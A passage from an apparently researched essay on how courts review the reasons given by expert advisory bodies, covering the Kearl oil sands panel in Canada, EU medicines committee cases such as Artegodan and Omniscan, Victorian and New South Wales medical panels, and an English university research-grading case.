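Two days later the environmental groups called the new rationale "evasive" and "convoluted" in the Pembina Institute's *Kearl Panel Fails to Answer Federal Court's Questions* (2008). Stephen Hazell of Sierra Club Canada objected that the panel had not explained how emissions equal to those of 800,000 vehicles could be insignificant, or how much Imperial's measures would reduce them. Simon Dyer of the Pembina Institute said the panel had accepted the province's endorsement without question. Myles Kitagawa of the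 Toxics Watch Society said it had confused greenhouse gases with smog.

Kitagawa's complaint is the weakest. The panel discussed other pollutants because its original conclusion had covered air quality as a whole, and it dealt with greenhouse gases under a separate heading. The other two complaints are fair. The panel gave no figure for the reduction and did not explain whether Imperial's forecast of 40 kilograms already assumed some of the twelve measures. If it did, those measures would not lower emissions below the forecast. Alberta's endorsement showed that a regulator accepted the target, which is weak evidence about the environmental effect of the emissions. The panel also had still not explained how limits per barrel would control total emissions.

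Part of the difficulty was that nobody had defined when a project's greenhouse gas emissions become significant. Kruger notes that the panel for another project, the Georgia Strait pipeline, commented on the lack of defined criteria in 2003. A panel can call one mine's emissions insignificant because they are a tiny share of the world's total, or significant because they add to a total that does immense harm. Requiring a panel to give reasons can reveal that it has no standard for its judgement, but someone else may have to supply the standard.

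The Government of Canada quoted the panel's new reasons at length, accepted them and left its original response unchanged. According to Kruger, it approved the mine on 5 June 2008, and nobody had challenged the new reasons.

### Reasons written after the conclusion

Critics of a duty to give reasons sometimes argue that it leads a committee to reach its conclusion on other grounds, or on none that it can identify, and then write whatever will defend it. The Kearl addendum considerably supports this objection. Tremblay-Lamer had told the panel to supply a rationale for its conclusion but had not told it to reconsider the conclusion. Two of the original members then returned to the same evidence and confirmed what they had published. They described their task as an attempt to "enhance and reformat" their views.

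The two documents don't show whether the members had these reasons all along. Alberta's 40-kilogram target and the coalition's carbon-neutral proposal both appear in the 2007 report's section on air emissions, but only one of the twelve measures, the control of leaks, appears there. The members may have had the other eleven in mind from Imperial's application and thought them too obvious to list, or they may have looked for them only in April 2008.

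Late reasons can still be useful, because other people can test them whatever the panel members' motives. Before the addendum, the groups could complain only that the panel had not explained itself. Two days after it appeared, they were asking for a missing number and disputing the weight the panel gave the province's opinion. Cabinet also had a clearer basis for its decision, including the panel's acknowledgement that the emissions were considerable and that it was relying on rules Alberta had not finished. The addendum did not change the decision, but it made the argument for it easier to test.

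The objection is much stronger against reasons written after a report is published than against reasons in general. If a panel tries to explain why intensity targets would make emissions insignificant before it reports, it may find that the explanation fails, and it can easily change its conclusion. After publication, it would have to admit a mistake in public, with a company already preparing the site. A judge who returns a report can reduce the pressure to defend the original conclusion by telling the panel to reconsider it as well as explain it, or by letting the parties comment on a draft. Either would take longer, but the Kearl panel spent less than four weeks on its additional rationale, and the government approved the mine within three months of the judgment.

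The Kearl panel had a statutory duty from the beginning to give reasons for its conclusions, but it still left out the step. As in the Midland case, someone could have asked for it early. Cabinet could have done so in the summer of 2007, before the mine received the permit it later lost.

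## The European medicines committee

Canada's Parliament required a "rationale" from the Kearl panel and left judges to decide how much explanation that meant. European Union (EU) medicines law is more detailed. The expert committee must give reasons, and the body that makes the decision must give its own and explain any disagreement with the committee. EU judges have also developed a standard for the committee's reasons, and their use of it is a good test of whether a court can check experts' reasoning without redoing the science.

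The Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use is part of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Each member state appoints one member, and the committee may add up to five others for their scientific expertise. It advises the European Commission, the EU's executive, which decides whether a company may sell a medicine throughout the EU. The Commission almost always follows the advice. A directive that governed some of these decisions in the 1990s used the word "exceptionally" for cases in which the Commission would depart from it.

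### From opinion to decision

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) sets out the procedure. A member called the rapporteur leads the assessment, and the committee has 210 days to give its opinion, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the company. Within 15 days of the final opinion, the EMA must send it to the Commission, the member states and the company, with a report on the assessment "stating the reasons for its conclusions". Other articles add to the committee's basic duty to give reasons.

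| Article | Who must explain | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 9(3) | The committee | Its conclusions on the medicine |
| 9(2) | The committee | Its conclusion after a company has asked it to look again |
| 61(7) | Members who disagree with the majority | The grounds for their position |
| 10(1) | The Commission | Any difference between its draft decision and the opinion |
| 81(1) | The Commission | Every decision to grant, refuse, change or withdraw an authorisation |

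Article 10(1) requires the Commission to give reasons when it departs from the committee's opinion, and US air-quality law imposes the same kind of duty. When the Commission agrees with the committee, it can explain its decision by attaching the committee's scientific conclusions. This works because the committee's document has to contain reasons, whereas a minister who attached the dam panel's one-line letter would not have explained the decision.

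The EMA must also publish the committee's assessment and its reasons for a favourable opinion, after removing commercially confidential information, along with a summary that the public can understand. In the Midland case, Bazelon wanted the reactor committee to write for laymen, but the Supreme Court found no statute that required it. EU legislators imposed such a requirement, and because they asked for both a technical report and a separate summary, they did not have to choose whether to put specialists or the public first.

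A company that receives an unfavourable opinion can ask the committee to re-examine it. The committee must appoint a different rapporteur and may use only the data it had the first time. This is better than what happened in the Kearl case, where the panel's two remaining members returned to defend their own conclusion in the middle of a lawsuit. The new rapporteur leads the re-examination before the Commission decides, though the committee is still reviewing its own opinion.

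Member states can also comment on the Commission's draft decision. If their comments raise important scientific questions that the opinion did not address, the application goes back to the EMA.

### Dissent on the record

The committee must try to reach a scientific consensus. If it fails, its opinion must contain the majority's position and the "divergent positions, with the grounds on which they are based". The advice that the Commission receives therefore includes any minority opinion, and a member who votes no must also give reasons. The same rule applies to the EMA's other scientific committees.

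The minutes, the opinion or both name the dissenters, according to the EMA's *Guidance document on voting in the framework of discussion and adoption*. If a company has asked for a re-examination, the agency waits for the result before publishing the names, presumably to protect members from pressure while the matter is open. Naming dissenters could make members less candid, because they represent national regulators and a government can see how its own appointee voted. To limit this risk, the regulation forbids member states to give members instructions that conflict with their tasks.

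The European Parliament and Council also require that, if the EMA's opinion fundamentally conflicts with that of another EU agency or scientific committee, the two bodies either resolve the conflict or publish a joint document clarifying the scientific points in dispute. The Commission then learns where the experts disagree, which it could not easily work out from two opposing conclusions.

### The appetite suppressants

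The leading judgment on the committee's reasons is *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), from the Court of First Instance (now the General Court). The case concerned amfepramone, phentermine and other amphetamine-like drugs that doctors in several member states had long prescribed for obesity.

The committee first reviewed these drugs in 1996, after Germany raised concerns about the risk of primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and often fatal disease of the arteries in the lungs. It found that patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average over a short course and regained weight as soon as they stopped. Nobody had shown a long-term benefit. The committee still considered the benefits greater than the risks, as long as the product information changed. The new text limited treatment to three months and to obese patients for whom a weight-reducing regimen alone had failed.

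In August 1999 the committee advised the opposite, and in March 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw the drugs. The committee's argument about amfepramone had three steps:

1. A treatment for obesity is effective only if it produces a significant loss of weight that lasts at least a year.
2. The average loss with amfepramone never exceeded 5.1 kilograms, and patients quickly regained weight afterwards. The one 12-month study had only 29 patients in the amfepramone group and lost a quarter of its participants.
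3. Amfepramone therefore lacks therapeutic efficacy, so it has no benefit to set against its risks.

Four members dissented. They wanted to suspend the drugs instead of withdrawing them, so that new trials could measure the long-term effects. The companies had offered to run such trials. The dissenters also pointed out that no significant new safety concern had appeared since 1996.

### The comprehensible link

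The companies sued the Commission, and the court reviewed the committee's opinion as part of its review of the Commission's decisions. The Commission did not have to follow the opinion, but it could not assess the science itself, so the law required it to consult the committee. The court therefore held that an unlawful opinion would make the Commission's decision unlawful too.

Advice can be harder to challenge in court in the United States. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, the Secretary of Commerce's report was not reviewable under the APA because the President took the final step. In the EU, the final step opens the advice to review. The companies had to wait for the Commission to act, but they could then challenge the committee's opinion as fully as if the committee had made the decision.

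The Court of First Instance held that it could not substitute its own assessment for the committee's, but could check whether the committee had functioned properly, whether the opinion was internally consistent and whether the reasons were adequate. For the reasons to be adequate, a reader must be able to identify the considerations behind the opinion, and the opinion must establish "a comprehensible link between the medical and/or scientific findings and its conclusions".

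The committee must also cite the main reports and expert opinions it relies on. If it departs significantly from the conclusions of reports that the companies supplied, it must explain why, and this duty is particularly strict when the science is uncertain. The committee itself owes this explanation to the people whose evidence it rejects.

The original Kearl report would have failed this test, because nothing in it linked the emissions figures to the panel's conclusion. But anyone who accepts the first two steps of the amfepramone opinion can see how the committee reached the third, and the committee explained what was wrong with the 12-month study. The judges would probably have upheld the opinion if they had required only a comprehensible link.

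### Why the withdrawals failed

The court annulled the decisions because the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal of the authorisations, a reason unrelated to science. The Commission had used a procedure that applied only to authorisations granted in certain ways under EU rules. These were national authorisations, which the Commission's 1996 decision had only harmonised.

The judges added that the decisions would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to make them. An authority that withdraws an authorised medicine must justify doing so with new scientific data or information. The committee was using the same data as in 1996 and had found no new risk, but its argument now started from the requirement that weight loss last at least a year. The Commission said that this requirement reflected a new consensus among doctors, and cited the committee's own guidance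 note and three national guidelines.

The court found that none of the four documents contained new data to explain a change of view or established the one-year criterion as the committee had applied it. The committee's note dealt with trials of new drugs or with the treatment of obesity in general. One passage largely restated the committee's own 1996 report, which had approved the drugs. The Scottish guideline, which the Commission had cited in support, described limiting drug treatment to three months as open to debate.

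The court had disclaimed any power to judge the science, but it still examined the committee's reasoning closely. The judges compared the committee's conclusion with the documents cited for it, which a careful reader from outside medicine can do without knowing how much weight a patient should lose. They could do this only because the committee had written down its criterion and its sources. If the committee had simply concluded that amfepramone was ineffective, the companies could have complained about missing reasons, but they could not have shown that the argument rested on a change of standard.

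The requirement for new data can be criticised because doctors can come to see that old evidence never justified a treatment, and patients gain nothing from waiting for another trial to confirm it. The Commission made a version of this argument with streptomycin, which may still act on the tuberculosis bacillus but which doctors no longer use against the disease because they recognise the value of other drugs. The court provided for some such cases by allowing an authority to withdraw a medicine without new data if it acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong. The Commission instead maintained that the 1996 decision had been right at the time, which made it very hard to explain why the same evidence now led to the opposite result.

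Without new data, the suspension the dissenters proposed would have been open to the same objection, because the provision the court applied set the same conditions for suspending a medicine as for withdrawing it.

The Commission appealed. In 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal because the Commission had lacked the power to order the withdrawals. It did not rule on the lower court's views on new data and on the committee's reasons. Those views had not been strictly necessary to the result in 2002 either, but they became influential because later judges adopted them.

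The companies' win did not put the drugs back on sale, because national authorities had already suspended or withdrawn them. The companies accepted at the hearing that if the Commission had lacked the power, any return to the market would depend on new national decisions.

### Departing from the experts

In *Artegodan*, the Commission had followed its advisers. Two months earlier, the same court had decided *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, in which the Council had not followed the advice it was given.

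The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. It was concerned that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass the resistance on to people. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the court's case law, notes that Pfizer was the world's only producer. The EU's Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned it.

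The court held that the Council could depart from this advice, because the committee only advised and the Council carried the political responsibility. But an institution that departs from a scientific opinion must give specific reasons for its own findings, compare them with the findings in the opinion, and explain why it is disregarding the experts. Its reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion.

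The last requirement is demanding. Suppose the medicines committee favours a new drug and the Commission wants to refuse it because of reports of liver damage. Under the *Pfizer* standard, the Commission would have to address the committee's analysis of the liver data and show, with evidence of similar quality, why a different conclusion was justified. Stating a preference for caution would not be enough. If the Commission agreed with the committee, it could simply attach the committee's opinion.

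This difference in effort probably helps to explain why the Commission rarely departs from the committee's advice. The difference protects patients from decisions that disguise a political preference, but it also shifts power to a committee that is not accountable to voters. That shift is acceptable only if the committee's reasons are good, since few people in the Commission could correct them.

The standard still allows departure. The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including one that the Council had breached its duty to state reasons, according to a case summary by the United Nations Environment Programme. The ban stayed in force.

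### "Plausible" and "possible"

The General Court's *GE Healthcare v Commission* (2019) shows how the *Artegodan* standard works when a committee does have new data. Omniscan is a contrast agent that doctors inject to make tumours and lesions easier to see in MRI scans. It contains the metal gadolinium, some of which stays in the brain. Gadolinium comes loose more easily from Omniscan and similar "linear" agents than from "macrocyclic" ones, and the brain retains about ten times as much of it from linear agents, for a year or longer.

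Doctors had given 300 million doses of gadolinium agents since 1988, and nobody had shown that the retained metal harmed the brain. The EMA's drug safety committee nevertheless advised suspending most linear agents in 2017. It reasoned that the effects might be subtle and delayed, that existing studies were too short to detect them, and that gadolinium injected directly into rats' nervous systems had changed their behaviour. It relied in part on about fifty studies published in 2016 and 2017. The medicines committee broadly agreed, though members from 12 of the then 28 member states and from Norway and Iceland dissented. The Commission suspended Omniscan that November.

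The manufacturer relied on an American study that had found no link between Omniscan and neurological disorders. Under *Artegodan*, the safety committee could not just ignore the study. It had explained that the sample was limited, the follow-up was fairly short for detecting long-term effects, and the account of the statistical methods was incomplete. The court accepted this explanation without deciding whether the committee was right about the study.

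GE Healthcare also argued that the medicines committee had undermined the safety committee's case by changing its description of harmful effects from "plausible" to "possible". The medicines committee made the change because "plausible" would imply a higher risk of harm. The court held that the change made no legal difference, since a potential risk can justify suspending a medicine. It also adopted the Commission's written argument that the medicines committee had chosen the weaker word to avoid alarming patients and still agreed with the safety committee on the substance.

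The first answer is sound if the law demands no more than a potential risk. The second is harder to accept, because the medicines committee had given its own reason for the change, which was about the size of the risk. A court that reviews stated reasons should be wary of replacing one with an explanation the defendant's lawyers offer later. In American law, *Chenery* confines an agency to the reasons it gave at the time.

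The company complained that the medicines committee had adopted the safety committee's view without making its own assessment. The court cited the 14 divergent positions as evidence of a real discussion. Dissenting opinions can therefore help to defend the majority's conclusion in court, even when they give the losing company its best scientific arguments.

### A refusal annulled over expert advice

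Hopveus was a proposed treatment for alcohol dependence. The committee gave an unfavourable opinion in October 2019, and its French developer, D & A Pharma, asked for a re-examination. The committee consulted an ad hoc group of experts, although the EMA had a standing advisory group on psychiatry. It then confirmed its opinion, and in July 2020 the Commission refused the application.

The company sued both the Commission and the EMA. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the General Court held that the company could not sue the EMA because the Commission had made the decision. But it still examined the EMA's procedure, because the Commission had relied on the committee's opinion. Among other things, the company objected to the choice of an ad hoc group and questioned the impartiality of two of its members. The General Court dismissed the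 case in 2022.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in March 2024 and annulled the refusal because of how the committee had taken expert advice. It did not decide the appeal on the quality of the committee's reasons. A well-argued opinion can still be unlawful if experts with conflicts of interest helped to form it, and readers may be unable to tell that from the opinion. Rules on conflicts of interest address this risk, which a duty to give reasons cannot remove.

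### Whether the courts check only form

These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show a fairly clear pattern. Companies won two of the three disputes over medicines, but neither win was because the committee had failed to connect its findings to its conclusions. The appetite suppressants case was decided on the Commission's powers, with the lack of new data as a further ground, and the Hopveus case was decided on procedure. In the Omniscan case, the manufacturer directly challenged the reasoning on neurological risk, and the court rejected its arguments.

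Critics can fairly say that such a standard rewards good drafting. Judges will usually uphold a mistaken conclusion if the committee describes the studies, criticises the company's evidence and reasons logically from there. In the Omniscan case, the judges could see that the safety committee had an answer to the point about the 300 million doses, but they could not tell whether that answer was right and did not try to.

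The usual argument against judges re-weighing clinical trials is that they would do it worse than the committee. The committee has members from every national regulator and can call on outside specialists, while a court hears two sets of lawyers and perhaps an expert or two. This is a good argument, but it does not show that anyone else catches the committee's scientific mistakes. The re-examination and the dissenters' published grounds are better evidence that someone does, because they let people who can judge the science see it before a case reaches court.

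The critics also underestimate what a check on reasoning can uncover. In *Artegodan* the judges found, by reading, that four documents did not support the claim for which the committee had cited them, which is a serious defect in a scientific argument. The standard is weakest when the cited evidence is real but the dispute is over how much weight it deserves, as it was with gadolinium.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would repeal and replace Regulation 726/2004, and the European Parliament (2024) adopted its first-reading position on the proposal. The court applied the comprehensible-link standard in *Artegodan* to decisions made under a 1975 directive, and in the Omniscan case under the 2001 code that had replaced that directive. The standard depends more on the committee's duty to state reasons than on the wording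 of any article, so it would probably still apply under a new regulation that keeps that duty.

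## Medical panels in Australia

EU judges expect the medicines committee to explain why it departs from scientific reports supplied by a company. Australia's highest court set a lower standard for the medical panels that assess injured workers in the state of Victoria, and it explained in unusual detail how it reached that decision.

### Doctors whose opinion binds a court

A dispute over an injury claim often depends on a medical question, such as whether a work accident caused a worker's current pain. In Victoria, a court, a conciliation officer or an insurer can send that question to a medical panel. An official called the Convenor chooses one or more doctors from a standing list to form the panel. They read the file, usually examine the worker, and answer the question. The list has 252 doctors, according to Medical Panels' *About Us*, and panels completed 4,540 opinions with reasons in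 2024–25.

A panel's answer, called an opinion, has more force than the advice of the Midland or Kearl experts. Section 68 of Victoria's Accident Compensation Act 1985 required courts to adopt it and accept it as "final and conclusive". A court still decided the claim, but it could not prefer another doctor's view on the medical question.

Section 68 gave a panel 60 days to form its opinion, unless whoever had asked the question agreed to a longer period, and another seven days to deliver it with written reasons. The 1992 version had required only a certificate stating the opinion, and a worker who wanted reasons had to request them under a general statute. In 2008 Peter Hanks QC, who reviewed the Act for the government, called the request an unnecessary step, since a panel giving an opinion would already have formulated its reasons. Parliament made written reasons compulsory in 2010, and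 a 2013 Act now imposes similar duties.

### Eyup Kocak's neck

The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013). Eyup Kocak injured his neck at work in 1996. His symptoms worsened, and in 2009 he started two court cases, one for statutory compensation and one for permission to sue his employer for damages. In the compensation case, the Magistrates' Court sent three questions to a panel of a musculoskeletal physician, a neurosurgeon and an orthopaedic surgeon.

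The panel gave six pages of reasons. Most of them recorded Kocak's history, the physical examination and what the doctors saw on his x-ray and MRI scan. On causation, the panel reasoned briefly that Kocak's 1996 soft tissue injury had healed and had not affected the degeneration now visible in his spine, which is common on scans of people who have no symptoms. It concluded that his present condition was therefore unrelated to the accident.

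A neurosurgeon engaged by Kocak had suggested instead that the accident might have caused a disc in the neck to prolapse, or might have aggravated existing wear. The panel listed Kocak's medical reports among the documents it had considered, but its reasons did not discuss this suggestion.

The Magistrates' Court adopted the opinion and dismissed the compensation case. The employer then said it would rely on the same opinion in the damages case, so Kocak asked the Supreme Court of Victoria to quash it for inadequate reasons. He lost before a single judge but won in the Court of Appeal. That court believed the opinion would bind every court deciding any matter under the Act. It therefore saw the panel's work as much like a judge's and expected the kind of reasons a judge gives after a trial. If the panel rejected other doctors' opinions that a party had relied on, it had to give a "comprehensible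 explanation" for doing so.

The High Court unanimously reversed this decision. It held that a panel's opinion binds only in the dispute for which it was requested. The compensation case was over, so the opinion had no legal effect left to quash. The employer therefore won the appeal but could not use the opinion to stop Kocak from arguing, in the damages case, that the accident had caused his condition. This was enough to decide the appeal, but the judges also ruled on the adequacy of the panel's reasons because they thought it was a question of public importance.

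### The actual path of reasoning

*Osmond* established that Australian common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so the High Court looked to the statute for the standard that a medical panel's reasons had to meet. Section 68 did not specify how detailed the reasons had to be. The benefits usually claimed for giving reasons, such as intellectual discipline and public confidence, also do not show how much detail a particular body should give. The Court inferred the standard from the panel's function and Parliament's purpose in requiring reasons.

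The High Court held that a medical panel's function is "neither arbitral nor adjudicative". Unlike a judge, who chooses between the cases that two parties present, a panel must form its own opinion using its own expertise. It must let the parties submit reports and arguments, and it may give weight to another doctor's view. The reasons it must give are those that led it to its own opinion.

To determine Parliament's purpose, the judges looked at the general statute under which workers had previously requested reasons. That statute required enough detail for a court to see whether the decision involved an error of law, and nothing suggested that Parliament had meant to change this when it made reasons compulsory. Less detail would leave legal errors uncorrected, while more would impose "a practical burden of cost and time" on an expert body without any further legal benefit.

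A panel must explain the reasoning it actually used to reach its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the panel made an error of law. It does not have to explain why it did not reach a different opinion, even if another doctor did.

The word "actual" excludes reasons that a panel composes afterwards to defend its conclusion, as critics suspected had happened in the Kearl case. It also supports the ruling on rival opinions. If the doctors formed their view from the scan and the examination, and a surgeon's letter played no part in it, a rebuttal of the letter would not describe how they reached their conclusion. The High Court accepted that a panel might leave out part of its real reasoning. A judge may sometimes infer the missing step from the question and from how other doctors dealt with it, and the reasons may then be inadequate.

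### Two versions of the same opinion

An invented case shows how the standard works. A warehouse worker hurt her right shoulder lifting a crate in March 2024, and she now has a torn tendon in it. A court asks a panel whether the injury caused the tear or materially contributed to it. The panel might write:

> The Panel read the documents listed in the schedule and examined the worker. Based on this material and its clinical experience, the Panel concluded that she has a torn tendon in the right shoulder and that the tear is not related to the injury of March 2024.

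This passage fails because it gives the sources and the answer but not the reasoning that connects them. The doctors may have thought that the lift did not damage the tendon, or that it caused a small tear, which grew for other reasons. In the second case, the injury did materially contribute, and the panel has made a legal error that no judge can detect from the passage.

The panel could instead write:

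> The worker told the Panel that her shoulder hurt immediately after the lift in March 2024, but that she was stacking high shelves again by May. Her doctor recorded full strength and movement that month, and an ultrasound showed no tear. In August 2025 she felt a sharp pain while gardening, and a scan two weeks later showed a torn tendon. The Panel considers that the lift strained her shoulder, that the strain had healed by May 2024 without weakening the tendon, and that the tendon tore in August 2025. The March 2024 injury therefore did not cause the tear or materially contribute to it.

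This version meets the standard because a judge can follow each step and confirm that the panel answered the right question. If the panel had concluded that the lift "was not the main cause of the tear", a judge with no medical training could see that it had applied the wrong test. The judge cannot tell whether the strain weakened the tendon, but the standard does not require that.

The second version would pass even if the panel had ignored a written opinion from the worker's surgeon that the ultrasound missed a small tear. To meet the Court of Appeal's standard, the panel would have needed to add something like: "Her surgeon believes the ultrasound missed a small tear. The Panel thinks this unlikely, because she had full strength in May 2024 and no pain for the next fifteen months."

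### What the losing party never learns

Those two extra sentences would matter a great deal to the worker, whose case depends on the surgeon's letter. Without them, she can find out why the panel thinks the tendon tore in the garden, but not what it thinks is wrong with her surgeon's explanation, or whether it took his letter seriously.

Kocak's lawyer told the High Court that one accident can injure both the soft tissue and the spine. The judges answered that the panel had implicitly found only a soft tissue injury, and that a court could decide without further explanation whether the evidence allowed that finding. This is a good answer if the only purpose of reasons is to let courts find legal errors. But the panel had recorded a prolapsed disc in Kocak's neck, and it never told him why it thought the accident had not caused the prolapse.

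In *Giving Reasons in the Personal Injury Commission, Including on Appeal*, a speech to members of the body that handles injury disputes in New South Wales, Justice Kirk of the state's Court of Appeal advised them to check, before finalising their reasons, that they had addressed every material point raised by the losing party (Kirk, 2025). He said the winner's arguments are generally less important. He also quoted his own court's remark that most judges have changed their minds while writing a judgment. If that is also true of doctors, they are probably most likely to change their minds when they have to answer the best argument against their view.

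Kirk cited a 2003 judgment from Western Australia that overturned a medical panel's decision because the panel gave inadequate reasons. The court accepted that a panel might reject a doctor's report for many reasons, perhaps because the doctor took a poor history or missed something on examination, but held that the panel should state its reasons. The High Court's ruling does not prevent a legislature from requiring panels to do so.

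The High Court gave no figures for the burden of writing longer reasons. An earlier edition of *About us* gives the Victorian panels' 2023–24 budget as about A$23.8 million for 4,161 completed opinions, or roughly A$5,700 each, including examinations and office costs. If one doctor took an hour to answer the main opposing report, at an assumed A$500, the cost of an opinion would rise by about 9%.

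The doctors' time may be the tighter limit. The Convenor appoints them case by case, and many presumably also have patients to see. The 2024–25 total was 18 opinions per listed doctor, but doctors worked on more than that on average because several often sit together. The Court of Appeal's rule would have applied to every medical opinion a party relied on, and a file can contain many. Lawyers would have had an incentive to submit more reports and then search the panel's reasons for one it had not answered. A duty to answer only the most important opposing report would give the losing party most of what she needs with much less work for the panel, although the parties could still argue about which report that was.

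### An unexplained disc tear

*Written reasons for the opinion of a Medical Panel*, a barristers' commentary from CommBar Matters, called it "perhaps unlikely" that the *Wingfoot* standard would affect the reasons other bodies had to write, because the standard depended on Victoria's peculiar legislative history. Judges in New South Wales have nevertheless applied it to the panels that assess motor accident injuries there.

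One of those panels assessed James Cahill, who was in a car accident in July 2020. He could claim damages for his lower back only if the injury was more serious than a "threshold injury", a category that includes most soft tissue injuries. He argued that he had radiculopathy, a disorder of a nerve root where it leaves the spine. The state's guidelines recognise radiculopathy only if a patient has at least two clinical signs. The first assessor found that the accident had not injured Cahill's back and attributed his symptoms to multiple sclerosis. In December 2024 a review panel found only one sign of radiculopathy, but concluded that the accident had torn the cartilage of a disc in his lower back, which was serious enough for him to claim damages.

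The panel based its decision in Cahill's case on a torn disc. As Smart, Dent and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can a medical assessor assess injuries that fall outside of the ambit*, this injury did not appear in the medical evidence, the parties' submissions or the panel's own detailed summary of that evidence, and the physical examination gave no basis for it. Cahill's insurer went to court, and in July 2025 Justice Adamson set the decision aside. She held that the panel had failed to set out its actual path of reasoning, and that it had treated the insurer unfairly by deciding the case on a point the insurer had no chance to answer. Insurance Business' *NRMA Insurance overturns review panel in Supreme Court motor injury case* (2025) reports that the dispute went to a panel with different members, so the original doctors, unlike the Kearl panel, could not supply the missing explanation.

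Cahill's disc may have been torn, but the panel did not explain how it reached that finding. Hunt (2025), in *Review panel wrong-footed by wingfoot*, called the finding "apparently random", though even a correct diagnosis can look random without an explanation. Kocak's panel had also left something unstated, but the judges could infer it from the steps the panel had written down. Cahill's panel gave them no steps to work from. Another New South Wales panel provided its reasoning with a brief explanation. According to Mondaq's *Disc herniations need for radiculopathy ruptured*, it pointed to evidence of large herniated discs and explained that these involved a rupture of the surrounding cartilage.

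Courts in the state do accept very brief reasons. In May 2025, the Court of Appeal upheld a medical assessor's reasoning in the case of Yangzom, a pedestrian hit by a vehicle on a crossing. Kirk, one of the judges, recalls that they found the reasoning "tolerably clear" although the assessor had stated his conclusion in "somewhat bald terms", and that they made allowance for his lack of legal training. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, in *Yangzom v Allianz Australia Insurance Limited* (2025). By contrast, Mondaq's *Tackling the battleground of causation primary versus secondary diagnoses* describes a panel that diagnosed a psychiatric condition and explained only that it had considered the material, re-examined the claimant and chosen the best fit for the symptoms. The judge found this explanation, which closely resembles the failing passage about the shoulder, "wholly inadequate".

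Victoria tries to catch such gaps before a panel issues its opinion. Under the Convenor's directions (Medical Panels, 2025), a panel that discovers an important matter nobody has raised must inform the parties and wait for their responses. Cahill's panel did not do this. The presiding doctor drafts the reasons and circulates them to the other members. The Convenor then checks them, with legal advice if necessary, and can ask the panel to reconsider any that are unclear. In the Midland case, Bazelon thought the licensing board should have done much the same with the reactor committee's letter.

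The directions set fewer requirements for handling disagreement. If the doctors on a panel differ, they decide among themselves how to resolve it. They need not record a minority opinion, so a worker whose claim fails on the view of two surgeons may never learn that a third agreed with her.

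## University research grading and drug appraisal in England

Victoria's medical panels must explain in writing how they reached an opinion. In 1993 the body that graded research in British universities argued in court that its panels could not do this, because a grade was a collective view that nobody could break down into its parts. English judges have since considered versions of this argument, that some expert judgements cannot usefully be put into words, in cases about psychiatric treatment and an osteoporosis drug.

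### A grade with no explanation

The Universities Funding Council distributed government money for research and gave more to departments with better grades. The High Court judgment *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993) describes how the 1992 grading worked. Universities listed up to two publications and two other public outputs for each researcher. A panel of typically five to eight specialists, with two or three advisers where necessary, then graded each subject on a five-point scale. The Council expected to give no research money to departments with the lowest grade.

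A minister told Parliament that the exercise had cost universities about £12.5 million and the Council £1 million (Hansard, 1993). The grades would guide the distribution of at least £2 billion over three to four years. The assessment therefore cost at most about 0.7% of the money that depended on it, and a paragraph of reasons from each panel would probably have added little to that cost.

The Institute of Dental Surgery, a college of the University of London, did only postgraduate teaching and research. In December 1992 the Council rated its research at level 2. The grade directly affected the institute's government grant and was likely to influence outside funders. The Council had promised to publish the names of the panel members, but it gave no reasons for the grade. The institute asked the High Court to quash the grade and order the Council to explain it.

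### Able to explain, but not obliged to

Mr Justice Sedley, who gave the court's judgment, did not believe that the panel was unable to explain itself. *Judgement day for dentistry experts* (Evans, 1995) quotes him as saying it would take "a great deal more than this" to persuade the court that distinguished academics cannot give reasons for their own judgement. Each member must have had reasons for an initial grade, and could have presented them to the others and revised them after the discussion.

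The court also criticised the Council for not having the panel members agree criteria in advance and then score each department against them. If they had done this, the reasons would already have existed when someone asked for them, and every department could have learned where it was strong or weak.

The institute still lost. English common law imposed no general duty to give reasons, so the institute needed an exception. According to Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), the 1993 judgment recognised two. Fairness could require reasons if the decision affected an interest that the law regards very highly, such as personal liberty, or if the decision looked "aberrant", meaning so odd that it needed explaining. The court did not treat research funding as an interest of the first kind. It also held that a pure academic judgement could not count as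 aberrant if it could be challenged only through the reasons for it.

The second holding is close to circular. To show that its grade was odd enough to need explaining, the institute had to know the panel's reasons, which were what it was asking for. In *Doody*, decided shortly before, the House of Lords had required the Home Secretary to explain the minimum terms he set for life prisoners. The UK Supreme Court later said that a main ground for that ruling was that a prisoner who was not given reasons could hardly tell whether the decision was unlawful. The institute had the same difficulty, but the court counted it against the institute's claim.

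### When a group has no shared reason

The Council's argument about group decisions was stronger. The case summary *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* records the court's view that giving reasons for a collective decision could be artificial. For example, suppose a panel of three is grading a department, which deserves grade 3 if its work is both original and rigorous, and grade 2 if it falls short on either.

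| Panel member | Original? | Rigorous? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Second | Yes | No | 2 |
| Third | No | Yes | 2 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | 2 |

Two of the three members vote for grade 2. But two of the three think the work is original and two of the three think it is rigorous, so the panel cannot truthfully write that it found the work lacking in either respect, and a chairman who had to give a single explanation might well invent one. Legal scholars call this mismatch between the panel's grade and its majority views the doctrinal paradox.

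The panel could, however, accurately report in one sentence that two members chose grade 2, one because the work lacked originality and the other because it lacked rigour. This would also show that the department would have received grade 3 if the panel had voted on each criterion separately, which the members would probably want to know before publishing the grade. So although the paradox is a good reason not to require a single collective rationale, it is a poor reason for the panel to give no explanation.

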